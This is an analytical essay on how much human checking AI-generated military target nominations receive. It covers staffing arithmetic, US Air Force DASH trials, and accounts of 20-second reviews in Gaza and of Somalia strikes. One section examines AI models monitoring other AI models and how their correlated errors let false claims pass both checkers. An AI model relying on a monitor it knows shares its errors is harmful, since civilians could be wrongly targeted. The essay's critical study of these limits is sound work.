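Quadrupling the time for checking identity adds only 12 percent to the total, because the watch accounts for 95 percent of the labor. A command's decisions about the watch therefore affect the total far more than how fast its analysts work at their desks.

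Many targets don't need a day's observation. More than 1,500 of the targets struck in Iran were air defenses, and a radar on a hilltop is usually easy to recognize. A command that receives 1,000 nominations a day would need 900 analysts to watch only the tenth where civilians are most likely, which is a large but possible staff.

Checking 1,000 nominations a day at a desk, with no new observation, would take 300 analysts. The Washington Post reports that some 300 soldiers worked around the clock in Israel's target center early in the Gaza war, and that vetting one recommendation took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. If each soldier vetted for eight hours a day, together they could handle 480 recommendations a day at five hours each, or 48,000 at three minutes each. A headcount is therefore little evidence of how well a center checks its targets unless the time per target is also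 known.

Colonel Jeff Pickler, deputy commander of the Army headquarters in Europe, told reporters that processing 1,500 targets a day is "beyond the human scope" and that the answer is AI and automation. He has a strong case for full checks, which would take 9,450 analysts and 1,500 feeds. Desk checks at 2.4 hours each would take 450 analysts, which is expensive but hardly beyond human capacity. His commander also wants to keep track of the targets, which would add sensor work that analysts can't do. If forces had to track each of the 1,500 targets for six hours, they would be following 375 at any moment.

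The formula can also show how many checks a fixed staff can complete. Twenty reviewers with eight productive hours each have 160 hours a day, enough for about three full checks or 67 desk checks. If they must handle 1,000 nominations in a day, each nomination gets 9.6 minutes. In that time a reviewer could read the summary, search the no-strike list and play a short video clip, but could not finish a damage estimate at the pace students manage.

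Testimony about Israeli reviews in Gaza described checks of 20 seconds each. At that rate, one person could clear all 1,000 nominations in under six hours. If a command reports only that a human reviewed every nomination, readers can't tell whether it used one analyst or 6,300.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small", but did not give a figure (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). The arithmetic supports his concern when a small staff has to clear many new nominations in a day, but not for targets that analysts had checked before the war.

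### How a backlog grows

When nominations arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the backlog grows by the difference every day:

backlog = (arrivals per day − checks completed per day) × days

Suppose the 315 analysts, who can complete 50 full checks a day, start receiving 150 nominations a day, the rate reported for Gaza in 2023. The backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 1,000 after ten days. A house nominated on the tenth day waits 20 days before anyone starts checking it. By then the weapons may be gone and a displaced family may have moved in.

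Matching the new rate would take 945 analysts in all, and would only stop the backlog from growing. Clearing the 1,000 nominations already waiting in another ten days, while keeping up with new ones, would take 1,575. Each new nomination would still need its 24-hour watch.

Queues form even when reviewers can keep up on average, because nominations do not arrive at even intervals. Take one officer who can approve or reject 30 an hour. If nominations arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard formula gives the average time from arrival to decision:

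hours = 1 ÷ (30 − arrivals per hour)

At 24 arrivals an hour, a nomination spends ten minutes in the system. At 27 it spends 20 minutes, and at 29 a full hour. Five more arrivals an hour thus make the wait and check take six times as long, even though the officer works at the same pace. A command that wants prompt checks therefore needs reviewers who are sometimes idle, which is hard to justify in a budget.

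Newman and colleagues modeled the US Air Force's process for urgent targets with software originally designed for factories. They measured how long each task waited, how long people worked on it and how busy each position was. In a sample result, processing a nomination, developing an attack, approving it and releasing the orders took between eight and 29 minutes in total, and about 20 on average. They warned that a new tool can perform its own step very well without speeding up the whole process, because it may only move the bottleneck.

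Nominating software can easily move the queue to the people who check, because it speeds up only the first step. Those people usually can't hire more staff or slow the software down, but they can spend less time on each nomination. If arrivals triple, cutting each check from 50.4 hours to 16.8 stops the backlog from growing. But 16.8 hours is too little for even one analyst to watch the target for 24 hours, so the team keeps pace by giving up that observation.

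### Targets prepared before a war

Analysts begin work on many targets years before the strikes, but the calculation for 1,000 a day assumes that they begin when the strikes do. Caine called the first day in Iran the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets. RUSI attributes that day's scale to decades of accumulated data. A store of targets prepared in advance is called a target bank.

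Full checks need far fewer people at once if they are spread over a year of preparation. One thousand checks at 50.4 hours each take 50,400 hours, which about 25 analysts working 2,000 hours a year could finish in a year. Each target needs a camera for only one day, so fewer than three continuous feeds could cover them all in that time. A thousand strikes on the first day are therefore not by themselves evidence of careless review.

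A drone can't normally circle an Iranian city in peacetime, so analysts would have to rely more on satellites and other sources. Surveillance completed last spring can't show who is in the building on the day of the attack.

Preparation varied widely between earlier campaigns. By 2002, according to Smith, the American plan for Iraq included 4,000 potential targets. Planners held two conferences in early 2003 to review every selected target and refine every aimpoint, and they drew up a no-strike list of more than 1,000 facilities. Even so, most strikes in the campaign hit dynamic targets. For Bosnia, analysts had developed 444 targets by 1995, and a joint UN and NATO board approved 87 of them for one planned campaign. In Kosovo, NATO started with 250 targets in 1999 and had 976 by the end of the 78-day campaign. Staff struggled to identify new targets and get them approved, even though they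 added only about nine a day.

A bank also creates permanent work, because buildings change use. Before the software, Israeli analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep refreshing it, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate the target before it entered the bank. The Washington Post calls this upkeep labor-intensive. In the United States, each entry in the database of potential targets has its own identification number, and agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence behind it, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*

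The staffing for upkeep depends on the size of the bank and how often analysts recheck it:

analysts = targets in the bank × hours per recheck ÷ (days between rechecks × productive hours per analyst)

Checking each target in a bank of 4,000 every 90 days, at 2.4 hours of desk work per check, takes about 13 analysts on duty every day. Adding a one-day watch to each recheck raises the number of analysts to 280 and requires about 44 feeds. If analysts recheck only every five years, the limit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff set in 2016 for revalidating target graphics, the desk checks take less than one full-time analyst.

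This saving lets wrong entries build up in the bank. Suppose 2 percent of the 4,000 sites change use each year (the rate is made up). The bank would gain about 80 wrong entries in the first year and have nearly 400 after five years without a check.

The American strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the Iran war, shows what can happen when target data is not kept up to date. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said Central Command built the coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Senator Tim Kaine, relying on press reports, wrote in a letter released by his office that an analyst had raised concerns about the site as early as 2019 but that officials kept revalidating it. By late November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings. If the account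 is right, officials reviewed the site again without resolving the analyst's objection. More frequent rechecks help only if someone has to answer doubts already on file and look at recent evidence.

Wars also use up target banks. Israel's ran low early in the Gaza war, and the military turned to software to refill it. In May 2026, the Pentagon drew up a new list for Iran that included mobile missile launchers and underground sites. Most of these were harder to find and track than the targets already hit, according to The EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026). In July 2026, after two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, the head of Central Command reported that the designated targets there were mostly exhausted, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026).

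Replacement targets aren't prepared years in advance. The 4,000 dynamic targets in Iran averaged about 105 a day, and there were 200 dynamic strikes in a single night, according to a Pentagon briefing transcribed by Iran Watch. Full checks on 105 targets a day would take about 660 analysts and 105 feeds. Even with that staff, a mobile launcher could drive away long before a 24-hour watch ended.

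## Which checks can be shortened and which cannot

A command that receives 1,000 nominations a day and can't employ thousands of analysts has to shorten each check. How much it can shorten a check without weakening it depends on why the check takes time. A database search can be shortened because it is slowed by how fast people type and read, but a week of observation can't be, because the routine under observation lasts a week.

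### Four groups of checks

| Checks | What makes them faster | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving records, comparing lists, calculating radii, formatting documents | Software | The inputs determine the right answer, so a faster method gives the same one |
| Reviewing imagery, estimating damage | More analysts at once | The work divides into parts that don't depend on each other |
| Establishing what buildings are for and how many people use them | Doing the work before the nomination | The facts usually change slowly |
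| Fresh observation, resolving conflicting sources, weighing civilian harm against military advantage | Very little | Observers have to wait for events, and the rest depends on judgment |

Faster retrieval can also make a check more accurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that American air planners have recently coordinated target lists mostly in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, and that classification rules and poor communications often force them to edit separate copies. If an officer moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list in one copy, a planner with an older copy may still send an aircraft there. A single shared database would prevent that mistake and save hours of copying.

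Adding analysts shortens a check without reducing the labor. If one analyst needs 100 minutes to check the 20 buildings around the flagged house, five analysts can finish in 20 minutes, but the check still takes 100 minutes of labor. Dividing the buildings among analysts can also hide connections. If two buildings share a generator and a fenced yard, an analyst checking both might notice that they are probably one clinic, while two analysts checking one each might not.

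Records prepared in advance save time on the day of a strike but go out of date, which matters most when an estimate depends on many buildings. If 1 percent of buildings change use each month during a war (an invented rate), and the changes are independent, the chance that all 20 records around the house are still right after a year is 9 percent. Construction changes more slowly than use, so a command could keep the old construction data and recheck only how the buildings are used before a strike.

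Often someone else did the earlier work. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a scenario in which a partner country's intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours building a pattern of life. An officer who has never met the cell's members then has ninety seconds to authorize the strike. That is enough time for one or two questions, so the officer may learn of the cell's doubts only if someone has put them at the top of the folder.

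Conflicting reports are hard to resolve quickly. If one informant calls a flagged house a weapons store and another calls it a clinic, software can find both reports in seconds and may show that one informant has been wrong before. But someone still has to decide whom to believe, or send a camera or a person to check the house.

Weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage is even harder to automate, because the two have no common unit and no agreed set of correct answers exists for testing software. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage estimation among the targeting tasks that AI tools now assist with or perform. It argues that if militaries automate proportionality assessments, the senior officers responsible for the risk must understand how accurate those assessments are. A command can check a casualty estimate by counting the casualties afterward,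 but it has no similar way to check whether the commander weighed those casualties correctly against the military advantage.

### Why faster desk work saves so little

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule about speeding up part of a task. Under Amdahl's law, the part that nobody accelerates limits the gain for the whole:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets. In the 50.4-hour example, the 24-hour watch takes 48 analyst-hours and the desk work takes 2.4, so *p* is about 0.048. Doubling the speed of the desk work reduces the total to 49.2 hours. If the desk work took no time, the total would be 48 hours, a saving of 4.8 percent and a speed-up of 1.05 times.

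Dropping the watch and leaving the desk work unchanged cuts total labor to 2.4 hours, a 95 percent reduction.

A commander who measures success in targets per day therefore gains 20 times as many analyst-hours by dropping the watch as by buying perfect desk software. Dropping the watch also leaves little trace, while everyone notices if a target escapes during it. Without the watch, the folder still looks complete, the log still shows that a human reviewed the target, and there is no record of the family that a camera would have shown.

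Better desk software strengthens this incentive. If the desk work took 24 analyst-hours, the watch would account for two-thirds of the labor, and a staff looking for savings could start elsewhere. At 2.4 hours, the watch is almost all that is left to cut. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that because AI does not speed up every step equally, leaders who see it move information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a judgment needs.

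Using software to select clips from the video is a less damaging way to save labor. If analysts spent two hours reviewing those clips instead of 48 hours watching the video, the check would take 4.4 analyst-hours, 91 percent less, but it would still occupy a camera for a day.

Software can shorten the desk work only so far, because someone has to check its output. *DealsFlow* (2026) reports a small civilian trial in which two analysts screened 20 applications for venture capital. Screening by hand took an average of 44.7 minutes per application. An AI tool cut this by 58 percent, to 18.9 minutes, half of which went on verifying and correcting the tool's report. Even if the tool had eliminated all the other work, those 9.5 minutes of checking would have limited the speed-up to less than fivefold. The trial did not measure whether the analysts reached different conclusions with the tool.

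Checking a target is a different job, but a similar reduction would cut the 2.4 hours of desk work to about one hour. The full check would still take 49 analyst-hours.

### Repeated vetting in the campaign against Islamic State

Shortening long approval chains looks like an easier way to save time. In his Air War College study, Beckett, a US Air Force Reserve lieutenant colonel, examined why planned strikes against Islamic State took so long. He interviewed five Air Force and Army officers, ranging from lieutenant colonel to major general, who knew the process firsthand. Four of them considered the process unresponsive.

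Early in the campaign, CENTCOM vetted targets from nearly 7,000 miles away, and partner nations also vetted them. One officer told Beckett that targets were still passing through at least seven entities about two years later. Another said that different organizations repeated the intelligence review, the choice of weapon and the damage estimate several times. In a draft history that Beckett quotes, a general said that each target took several days of coordination with US agencies and the Iraqis. An interviewed officer recalled that CENTCOM took weeks to approve weapon choices.

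Staff in the strike cell eventually invented a workaround called "Planned Dynamic", which bypassed joint doctrine and led to strikes in as little as three hours. Beckett recommends that the Air Force adopt it as a third type of targeting, alongside deliberate and dynamic, once it proves viable.

Beckett calls the vetting redundant and ranks it among the three main causes of delay, along with too little intelligence capacity and too few surveillance aircraft. The shortage of intelligence staff probably worsened the delay from repeated vetting, since each extra review took people away from other targets. Beckett suggests that sensors with automatic target recognition could speed up vetting or "potentially even abolish" it.

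Beckett's evidence that the process was slow is fairly strong, because officers from two services and several posts described similar delays. His evidence that the reviews were redundant is much weaker. His list of interview questions covers bottlenecks, approval times and opportunities for automation, but not how many errors the reviews caught. He also does not compare civilian harm from the three-hour strikes with harm from the slower ones. If one of the seven entities regularly stopped strikes on the wrong building, removing it would have saved time but led to more deaths.

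Recognition software also does a narrower job than vetting. Beckett cites a 2018 program that correctly classified 99.55 percent of 2,420 radar images. Such a program could be very useful for telling a tank from a truck, but a radar image does not show whether a man renting a house belongs to Islamic State.

### When a second review is worth having

A repeated review is useful if it can catch errors that earlier reviewers missed. If each review misses 20 percent of wrong targets, two independent reviews together miss only 4 percent. But if the second reviewer reads the same folder and reasons in the same way, the pair still misses 20 percent.

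If each review misses one wrong target in five, seven fully independent reviews would all miss about one in 78,000, while seven that duplicate each other would still miss one in five. Both sets could take the same labor, 16.8 analyst-hours if each review takes 2.4. The number of bodies that approved a target is therefore poor evidence of how well anyone checked it.

By this test, a second office mostly wastes its time if it recalculates the damage estimate for the flagged house from the same inputs, because it can catch only arithmetic mistakes, which software could find in seconds. An office that uses a newer image or its own intercepted calls adds an independent check.

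Some reviews that look repetitive serve a purpose other than checking the evidence. A partner nation's lawyer may apply stricter national rules to facts that everyone accepts. A review on the morning of the strike may follow the same steps as one from the previous month, but the street may have changed since.

Before removing a review, a command could check past folders to see whether the reviewing office ever used evidence that nobody had used before it, and whether it ever changed or stopped a target as a result. If it did neither, the review probably only added delay. If the office found errors, the command could keep its review and run it at the same time as the others. Seven one-day reviews take a week in sequence but a day in parallel. Working in parallel may also make the reviewers more independent, because none of them can see that others have already approved the target.

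An independent check can be quick. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, relays the legal scholar Marko Milanovic's argument that journalists identified the school in Minab as civilian using only open sources, so the military probably could have done so too. The journalists already knew which building to look at and that something had gone wrong. Still, searching public sources takes minutes or hours, and it would have been more likely to reveal the school than validating the old target record again.

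### What AI assistance saved in US Air Force trials

The US Air Force has measured AI assistance in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each one, software teams spent about two weeks building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a battle, and tested the tools in simulated combat. Three DASH experiments took place in 2025. A follow-up in May 2026, called MASH, linked tools for all three tasks.

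| Trial | Task | People without the new tools | With AI | Published quality figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with humans |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to identified targets | Three options in 16 minutes | Ten options in about eight seconds | Errors on par with humans; one tool about 70 percent valid |
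| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a full course of action | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | Best tool 97 percent viable, humans 48 percent |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | None |

Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reports that battle managers in the first experiment worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the new software. Because the unassisted round always came first, practice may account for part of the sevenfold gain, though probably not most of it.

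Published speed-ups for DASH 2 vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated a 400-fold gain by dividing the time by the number of options, using figures from Major General Robert Claude.

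The number of options a tool produces can be a misleading measure of checking labor, because a commander carries out only a few of them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours. The software ranked its options, so a battle manager could check only the first few, but would then be relying on the ranking.

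Claude said not all the plans were viable and the mistakes were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. Subtle mistakes take longer to find than absurd ones. One company's tool produced valid recommendations about 70 percent of the time. Ohlund said a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent. That seems plausible for two-week-old software, but nobody had yet tested the fixed version.

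The most impressive-looking comparison comes from DASH 3, where 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the human plans (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 2026). But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organizers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of documents and one hour. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and planning a course of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

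The MASH figures come from one captain's description of his team's work, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). His team needed nearly an hour per tasking at first and, a week later, about ten minutes with the tool. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still under way but the early results strongly resembled the previous speed gains.

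Four trials provide convincing evidence that software greatly speeds up this kind of planning. DASH 2 is also some evidence against Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's view that AI is unlikely to choose weapons and plan attacks reliably without experienced people, since the software made errors no more often than experienced people did. However, the published results concern what to do about a target and do not show whether anyone would notice that the target was a school.

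### The case for compression

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, wrote on X in March 2026 that advanced AI tools can turn "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. His description fits retrieval, list comparison and formatting well. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who quote him, estimate that software could cut the work of allocating aircraft to targets from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of them spent on human review. They point out that staff planning ammunition resupply could use the saved time either to respond faster or to examine the plan more carefully, and targeting staffs have the same choice.

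Hart (2025), in *Redesigning NATO’s Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, argues that the alliance must expand its targeting capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeting staff. Hart is a retired British air vice-marshal who advises Oracle, a seller of cloud computing, which his proposal would require. He writes that NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day in Libya in 2011, partly because of its own procedures, and that a major war would demand hundreds a day. A tenfold increase would bring the Libyan rate to 200 or 300 a day.

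Hart's case is most persuasive for weapons that are already firing. A gun that is shelling a town is clearly a weapon in use, and more people could die during a day spent watching it. The same reasoning does not apply to a house that may contain crates. Hart wants control over attacks to vary with the target and the situation, so his argument does not require the same speed for every target.

Slow approval can also let important people escape. Retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and asked how many people had died as a result. No one can answer that reliably, but refusing or delaying a strike has consequences too. In the same article, a Defense Department official said that using speed to gain an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk.

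Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party to a conflict that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for failing to take precautions. It is reasonable to treat a command that creates its own shortage of time, for example by setting itself a quota of 1,000 targets a day, differently from soldiers under fire, who have little control over how long they have.

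### Using one AI model to check another

Commands may hope to avoid the delay of a second check by giving it to another AI model. Warrior Maven's *Technical Paradox Army Uses AI Enabled Agents to Improve AI Reliability* reports that US Army thinkers are working on AI agents that would monitor other AI systems' determinations under human supervision, for example to confirm that a system has correctly told friend from foe. Such a check could take seconds and catch many slips in reasoning, but it is not independent if both models use the same data. If their shared database lists a clinic as a warehouse, the second model will probably repeat the error.

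Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so pairing better models will not necessarily make a better pair.

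Adding more models helps less than one would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families, mostly on judging how pairs of sentences relate. Together, the judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would. A commander should therefore not treat approvals of a nomination by nine models as nine independent opinions.

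Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The values *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts. The correlation *ρ* is zero if their errors are unrelated and one if two equally accurate checkers make the same errors. Suppose a command receives 1,000 wrong nominations, two models check them, and each model accepts 10 percent. If their errors are unrelated, both models would accept ten of the same nominations. Using one method, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Both models would accept about 42 of the same wrong nominations at the first correlation and about 33 at the second.

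In the actual tests, choosing models from different families made almost no difference. With one way of reading the models' internal states, two models from the same family accepted the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two from different families. With another, the rate was slightly higher across families. In the worst case for the models' written answers, 37 percent of the claims that both models accepted were false. These tests used general factual claims and openly available models, so the percentages do not transfer to military systems. But two targeting systems might also be misled by a shared faulty database, which the tested models did not have.

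Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that takes little work and does not require knowing the right answer. For the flagged house, a reviewer could separately ask each model whether the building is a weapons store and whether it is not. A model that answers yes to both questions has contradicted itself, and if both models do so, they must share an error. In the experiments, the test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers. It cannot detect the error when a model consistently identifies a clinic as a weapons store.

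Giving the second model different evidence would probably help more than choosing a different brand of model. In the Air & Space Forces Magazine article, Palantir's engineers proposed supplementing the no-strike list with phone locations, recent photographs and videos from social media or aid groups. If a recent video shows patients entering the flagged house and the nominating system has not already used it, a second model could find it in seconds and pass it to an analyst. If nobody has filmed the house since it became a clinic, the command still needs to send a camera.

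## What review became in Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The most detailed public testimony about how people review machine nominations under pressure comes from Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. For Somalia, the evidence is mostly counts of strikes and deaths from before and after the software came into use. For Iran, it mostly concerns one school and an inquiry that the Pentagon has not published.

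### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

Israel's Lavender system marks people as targets, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings. The main account of how officers reviewed Lavender's output is Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call.

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. He does not name them, so outsiders can't check how much of the process each one saw. In *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), he describes his sources as either whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening or people who speak openly because they think all of Israel's actions in the war are justified. The second type have little reason to make the reviews sound careless. One officer defended the practice to Abraham, saying a junior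 militant was not worth the labor of a proper check.

Before this war, according to the officers, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. For each one, an officer had to cross-check the evidence of his role, get his address and contact details, and find out when he was at home, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank, although it did not know who most of the junior members were.

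Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be one. The number of targets depended on where the army set the threshold. At its peak, the list had about 37,000 names. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, they attacked at a lower threshold.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen a name. For junior militants, the only remaining identity check was to confirm that the target was male, because Hamas's military wing has no women. B. suggested that hearing a voice was enough. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, checked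 dozens a day, and said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. The same list would take 111,000 hours at three hours per name, which is the low end of the estimate for confirming a building from good records.

If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to the military wing. B. said most mistakes came from phones that a militant had given to his son, his older brother or a stranger. Checking for a male voice would catch a phone given to a militant's wife, but not one given to his son. It would also miss a policeman whose calls resembled a militant's, or a man who shared a militant's name and nickname.

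### Who else was in the house, and was the target there?

The 20 seconds covered only the check of the target's identity. B. said a strike still required a review of collateral damage, but the officers described that review as mostly automatic too.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time verifying how many people were in a house. In the full text of Abraham's article, which Transcend republished, officers said that software now did this by estimating how many people had lived in each house before the war and reducing that number by the share of the neighborhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, the software counted a house with ten residents as having five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check the figure.

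An estimate like this can be right on average but wrong for every house. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each, and five of the ten families left. The software would count five people in each house, and the total of 50 would be correct. But if the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to five civilians, all ten houses would qualify, including the five with ten people inside. Families sheltering together make the problem worse. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

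Anonymous testimony is not the only evidence that such phone-based estimates exist. Transcend's text cites a New York Times report from October 2023 in which an Israeli general, Udi Ben Muha, discussed a system that used mobile phone data to estimate how many people had left northern Gaza. He said that it was not "100 percent perfect" but gave officers the information they needed. Human Rights Watch (2024) also examined an Israeli tool that uses cell tower data to monitor evacuations. Its analysis drew partly on material that the military had published online, apparently by mistake.

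Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his home. Officers did not always check the location again before the strike. One officer described a man who was at home at eight in the evening. By the time the air force bombed the building at three in the morning, he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Three officers said they had witnessed a case in which the army bombed a house and the target turned out not to be there.

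A final check before the bomb fell would have caught some of these errors. An analyst might have needed only five minutes to confirm the phone's position just before three o'clock, although the check would not have shown who was carrying it.

According to the officers, the army also stopped doing its usual assessments after strikes on junior militants. In earlier wars, analysts listened to relatives' phone calls to learn who had died. Now the air force told officers whether the building had blown up, and they moved on. Without those assessments, the army could not learn how often its quick checks had failed. O'Connor reports that Larry Lewis told Newsweek the biggest risk with military AI is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

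It is hard to tell how many strikes followed a 20-second check. The army approved the lists about two weeks into the war, but one officer said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. Another said the tracking programs did not include everyone on Lavender's list until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or remembered the dates differently. The 20-second figure also comes from B.'s description of his own work, so it can't be taken as an average for the whole army.

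### Reviewing buildings from a checklist

There is less evidence on Gospel. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. One, who had worked in the directorate that produces targets, said staff followed a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced. A former officer said that a person looks over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Neither said how many seconds or minutes a review took.

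According to these sources, each target file contains an estimate of how many civilians would die. When the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could attack every target whose file showed five or fewer. The estimate therefore largely determined whether a strike was approved, and an underestimate could lead officers to approve a strike that the directive was supposed to forbid.

The two investigations differ on how good the collateral damage estimates were. In 2023, one source said that the army knew "exactly" how much collateral damage to expect in every home. In 2024, another said that the model had no connection to reality. Both sources may be describing the same files, since an officer who sees a precise number in every file could easily believe that someone has counted the residents.

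### The Israeli military's answer

The IDF rejects this account. In its reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It said its procedures require an independent examination of each target and an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm, and that officers do not make these assessments by category. In a separate statement to Abraham, it called its AI systems "auxiliary tools" that help officers decide whether someone is a militant.

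The IDF's denial that it uses AI to identify terrorists is hard to reconcile with footage Abraham obtained of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University. In it, the commander of an Israeli military intelligence center for data science and AI described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said that his staff rank the results and set a threshold, and that the army first used the tool in May 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The lecture is good evidence that such a tool exists, but it provides little evidence of how carefully officers checked the tool's results two years after its first use.

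The dispute over review is harder to settle. The IDF's statements mostly describe the rules, while the officers described what they did. Both accounts could be true if officers skipped the independent examination that the rules require. A log of when each reviewer opened a file, which sources they looked at and when they approved it would resolve much of the disagreement, but the IDF has not published one.

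Later reporting has not independently confirmed the 20-second figure. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not a second investigation. The Washington Post's range of three minutes to five hours suggests that review time varied widely, and even its lower end is nine times as long as B.'s check. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, although the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports the military's claim that Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

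The testimony is credible enough to take seriously because several officers described the same practice, some without objecting to it, and parts of their account match public statements. But it establishes only how some officers worked in one period, and the army disputes their account.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon program to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. In her 2026 book *Project Maven*, the journalist Katrina Manson reported that its software reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looks at civilian harm before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarizes the figures:

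| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | Over 1 in 5 | Over 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and 19 from more deaths per strike.

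The rise in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes in the first period were harmful, or one in seven, compared with about 31 of the later 153. A few more reports of harm in the first period would have removed most of the difference.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without any software.

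The way deaths were counted may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. A different team, or the same team with better local contacts, might have recorded deaths that would have been missed a few years earlier.

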